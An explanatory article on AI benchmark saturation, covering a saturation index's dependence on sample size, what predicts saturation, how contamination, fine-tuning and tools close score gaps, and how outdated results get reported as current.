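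The ceiling on scores may be below 100% because some answer keys are wrong. Stanford HAI reports that between 2% and 42% of the questions on nine common tests are invalid. But its chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If so, the rate for a whole test could be much lower.

To measure how tightly the top scores cluster, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and divide the gap by its standard error:

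R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/m].

The saturation index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the first- and fifth-ranked models have the same score and falls toward 0 as the gap between their scores grows. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to √n by default, where n is the number of questions, instead of using n itself as in Miller's formula. Their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and if m were n, the largest tests would hardly ever count as saturated.

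In the original results for Humanity's Sixth Sense, the best model scored 0.536 and the fifth 0.408, on 522 questions. With the default, m is √522 ≈ 22.8, so

SE = √[(0.536 × 0.464 + 0.408 × 0.592)/22.8] ≈ 0.146,

R = 0.128/0.146 ≈ 0.87, and the index is exp(−0.87²) ≈ 0.47, which counts as moderate. The result depends heavily on m:

| m | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
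| 1 (ignores test size) | 70 points | 0.18 | 0.97 | Very high |
| √522 ≈ 22.8 (default) | 14.6 points | 0.87 | 0.47 | Moderate |
| 522 | 3.1 points | 4.2 | Almost 0 | Very low |

The same five models can thus make the test look completely saturated or not saturated at all, depending on the setting. Akhtar and colleagues compared these settings on all their tests. The order of the tests changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between √n and the full n, but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same one of the five categories. The index is therefore useful for comparing tests, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular test still separates models.

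The full n is the right choice for that. With it, two models need to be about six points apart on Humanity's Sixth Sense to be told apart, whereas √n would require 29 points. GPT-6 Astra's original seven-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is just large enough, but Gemini 4 Argon's 1.8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small. The test can therefore separate the first model from the fifth, but it can't determine which model ranks first.

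The index can also be high when models have stalled far below human accuracy, because Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling. Suppose the top five models scored between 52% and 56% on the 344 held-out videos of IntPhys 2. The index would be 0.94, which counts as very high saturation, even though people score 92.4%.

### What predicts saturation, and what doesn't

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-only tests, and 29 had high or very high saturation. They deliberately left out tests with images or video, so their findings may not apply to the visual tests.

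Older tests seem more likely to be saturated. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend isn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in an analysis that combined all the properties. The 42.9% is perhaps the more useful number, since it shows that many tests saturate before they are two years old. Old tests may also look more durable than they are, because those taken from AI companies' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and companies have little reason to keep reporting a test that no longer separates models.

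The other consistent predictor was size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly because the index's formula includes √n, where n is the number of questions. If Humanity's Sixth Sense had 16 times as many questions and the same scores, √n would be four times as large, R would double, and the index would fall from 0.47 to 0.05. Still, more questions make small differences easier to detect, and many of the visual tests are very small. VPCT has 100 diagrams and Blueprint-Bench 2 has 50 apartments.

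Akhtar and colleagues found no measurable difference in saturation between tests with private data and the rest, and they conclude that designers shouldn't rely on privacy. But only four of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to tell whether privacy helps. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private tests that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%.

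The purpose of keeping a test private is to keep its answers out of training data. Privacy won't stop models from getting better at the task, and a private test that saturates because they improved has still worked as intended.

Tests with free answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. Saturation was not significantly related to how often other papers cited a test once the researchers allowed for the test's age. Tests written by experts seemed to resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

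Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why a fixed test wears out. An item of difficulty θ helps to separate the best models, whose capability is c, by the amount

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where φ is largest when θ equals c, and z runs from 0 to 1 with how far training or tuning has made the item predictable. An item that every leading model solves contributes nothing, and neither does one that they all fail. As models improve, the useful items are an ever smaller group at the hard end.

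Esposito and Zhang conclude that replacing test items that are no longer useful gets steadily more expensive, because only experts, who are scarce, can write harder ones. That applies better to university-level exams than to visual tests, for which any adult can supply the answers. Designers of visual tests instead run short of tasks that models fail and people still find easy. ARC-AGI is an example, since each new version takes people longer than the last.

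### How a gap closes

General-purpose models may have become better overall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities over past year* describes rapid growth on tests of mathematics, coding, common sense and visual understanding. When scores on many unrelated tests rise together, special preparation for each test is a less likely explanation. The jump on VPCT between August and November 2025 may reflect this general improvement, though outsiders can't rule out training on similar diagrams.

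Training on similar data can close a gap much faster, and some designers now publish a training set with their test. *HumanPhys* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on measurable facts about people in images and videos, such as how far apart two people are, how fast someone walks or how often someone blinks. Software produced the 2,500 test questions and about 377,000 training questions by the same method, but from different recordings or scenes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on several combinations of data. 3DSRBench and ViewSpatial are other spatial tests.

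| | HumanPhys | 3DSRBench | ViewSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, no extra training | 26.7 | 62.1 | 43.6 |
| Trained on HumanPhys data | 74.1 | 50.0 | 36.9 |
| Trained on two other spatial datasets | 29.7 | 59.9 | 45.9 |
| Trained on all three | 74.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 50.3 | | |
| People | 52.5 | | |

The paper that introduced the test also reported a small model that outscored both people and GPT-6 Sol on it. The model's score on 3DSRBench fell by 12 points, though, so it hadn't become better at spatial tasks in general. It may, for example, have learned how distances look through the particular cameras in the source recordings. Adding the other datasets recovered most of the loss on 3DSRBench, but those datasets alone raised the HumanPhys score by only three points.

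Beating the human score means less here than on BabyVision. The score comes from 647 answers by ten volunteers from the researchers' own institution. The volunteers scored only 33.8 on distances between people and 32.4 on speeds, where the scoring, as in QuantiPhy, gives partial credit for near misses.

Fine-tuning on items like those in *Same Space or Not* had a similar effect, and so does training video generators. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) provides a million training clips for puzzles such as guiding a dot through a maze to a key and then a door. Training on half of them raised one generator's score from 0.41 to 0.76 on new examples of the puzzle types it had practiced, and from 0.33 to 0.61 on types it had never seen. People scored 0.96 and 0.99, so training closed about 64% of the gap with people on familiar types and 43% on unfamiliar ones. The scores barely moved after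 the first 200,000 clips. Keeping some puzzle types out of the training set, as this suite does, shows how much of an improvement carries over to new ones.

Tools can narrow a gap without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a calculator, a camera model and software that reconstructs a scene in 3D. Its score on 1,050 questions rose from 41.2 to 56.6, and its score on working out how a camera had moved through a room rose from 42.3 to 75.2. The camera model included the real lens data for some of the recordings, so part of the improvement came from extra information.

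Contamination can raise a model's score without any new ability, and it is hard to detect from outside. Epoch AI notes that Scale AI tested most models on EnigmaEval, a set of puzzle-hunt problems, after the puzzles were public, and that its leaderboard marks those results with a warning. Scale Labs also lists a model on its leaderboards only the first time the model's developer encounters the questions. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude Gemini 4 Argon from first place on Humanity's Sixth Sense, because Google's servers had already received the questions when Guo and colleagues tested four older Gemini models. Scale Labs may interpret the rule differently, or have an agreement that Google won't keep the questions.

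New test items can help tell these causes apart. If a model's score drops on new questions of the same type, the model had probably seen the old ones. If the score drops only when the question type or image source changes, the model probably learned something specific to the test. Running the model without its tools shows how much they contributed.

### Out of date on publication

Researchers test the models available at the time, and months can pass before a conference publishes the paper. On VPCT, a paper published in November 2025 with GPT-5's score from that August would have understated the best model's score by 25 points.

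The listing for *BabyVision* at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives January's best score of 49.7 and describes what "current" models can't do. By June, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Kimi K2.6 at 68.5%. The ICML listing describes the experiment accurately, but someone reading it in the second half of the year would take "current" to mean the models available then.

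Akhtar and colleagues' study of saturation, which also appeared at ICML 2026, has the same problem. It lists ARC-AGI among the expert-made tests that remain unsaturated, but by the middle of that year the best models had reached at least 95% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

Surveys can add a further delay by copying old leaderboards. Stanford HAI reports that as of 2025 no model had reached the human score of 74.4% on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos, and the best had scored 66%. But the newest model in that ranking from a leading American company is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The ranking for MVBench, another video test, has no model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in its top 15. Neither ranking shows what the best models of early 2026 could do, although Stanford HAI presents the scores as the state of the field at that time.

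News reports make old failures look permanent when they use the present tense. The Decoder wrote in its headline about BabyVision that even the best models "fail" at such tasks. In the January results it reported, the best model scored 20.5% at counting stacked blocks, and most models scored zero at tracing lines through crossings. The headline reads the same a year later. R&D World, a trade publication, avoided this problem in its report on GPT-6 Astra by giving the scores from ARC-AGI-3's launch, all below 1%, alongside the new ones.

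An outdated low score can do more harm than an outdated high one, because people use low scores as reassurance. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes how researchers and companies have pointed to low scores as evidence that AI can't yet do certain things, including dangerous ones. A low score can serve as an upper limit only for the model that got it, with the tools and settings it had. Anyone who treated BabyVision's 49.7% as a limit on what a model could do with Python would have been wrong within months.

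### Mistaking the test for the ability

Beating a test also doesn't show that a model has the ability named in the test's title. VPCT is a test of "visual physics comprehension", but a model that scores 91% has shown only that it can usually predict where a ball will end up in one style of diagram. A reader who saw only the 74.1 in the HumanPhys experiment would think that the small model understood space better than people do.

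Success on a hard task doesn't guarantee success on an easy one. Stanford HAI notes that Gemini Deep Think performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on ClockBench read only 50.1% of analog clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. The clock score may itself be out of date.

Beating a test is good evidence for a narrower claim. If models fail on new kinds of diagram, the 91% result is still valid, but it generalizes less widely. The best evidence for a broad claim is a model's success on several tests that it wasn't trained on and that different people made in different ways.

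### Keeping results current

The easiest remedy is to put the date and conditions in the claim. For example, readers can check that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and without tools, answered 53.6% of the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense in results from October 2026. They can't check "AI can't infer what a picture doesn't show", which was never quite true. The conditions matter as much as the date. No model in Kimi K2.6's model card scored above 51.6% on BabyVision without tools, so the 68.5% on LLM Stats must be a result with Python. Comparing it with January's 49.7% would make the models' progress without tools look much larger than it was.

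Even a claim with a date attached goes out of date, so someone has to run the test again. This is often affordable. The 25 models in Guo and colleagues' study used about 4,000 reasoning tokens per question on average, so three attempts at all 522 questions would take one model about 6 million reasoning tokens, plus the images and video frames. A full run of ARC-AGI-3, however, costs thousands of dollars. Conferences could ask authors to add results for one current model before they submit the final version. Retesting one of the original models also helps, because a different score would reveal that the setup had changed, but this isn't always possible because companies withdraw old models.

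New versions of a test restore the gap, but their scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Designers could run the same models on both versions for a while to show how the scores relate. ARC Prize in effect does this when it reports results for several versions at once.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend refreshing tests regularly, for instance by rotating hidden sets of questions. Esposito and Zhang propose protected pools of questions that change over time, with published rules for writing and scoring them. This would make contamination and tuning to the test harder, but outsiders couldn't check for ambiguous answer keys or questions that few people would find easy. Designers could publish each set of questions when they retire it.

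Adding items can also keep a test useful for longer, but only until models score 100%. VPCT would need about 310 diagrams instead of 100 to separate a model that scores 91% from one that scores 95%, and three volunteers could still check them.

Designers can decide in advance when to stop using a test to rank the best models. Akhtar and colleagues recommend such rules but don't give a threshold. Scale AI already has a section for "legacy" leaderboards. A reasonable rule would require both conditions in Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation: the top models can't be told apart even at the full sample size, and their scores are near the ceiling. If only the first condition is met, as may have happened with IntPhys 2 in 2025, retiring the test would be premature because a better model could make it informative again. A retired test can still be useful for small models, or for checking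 that a new model hasn't lost an ability its predecessor had.
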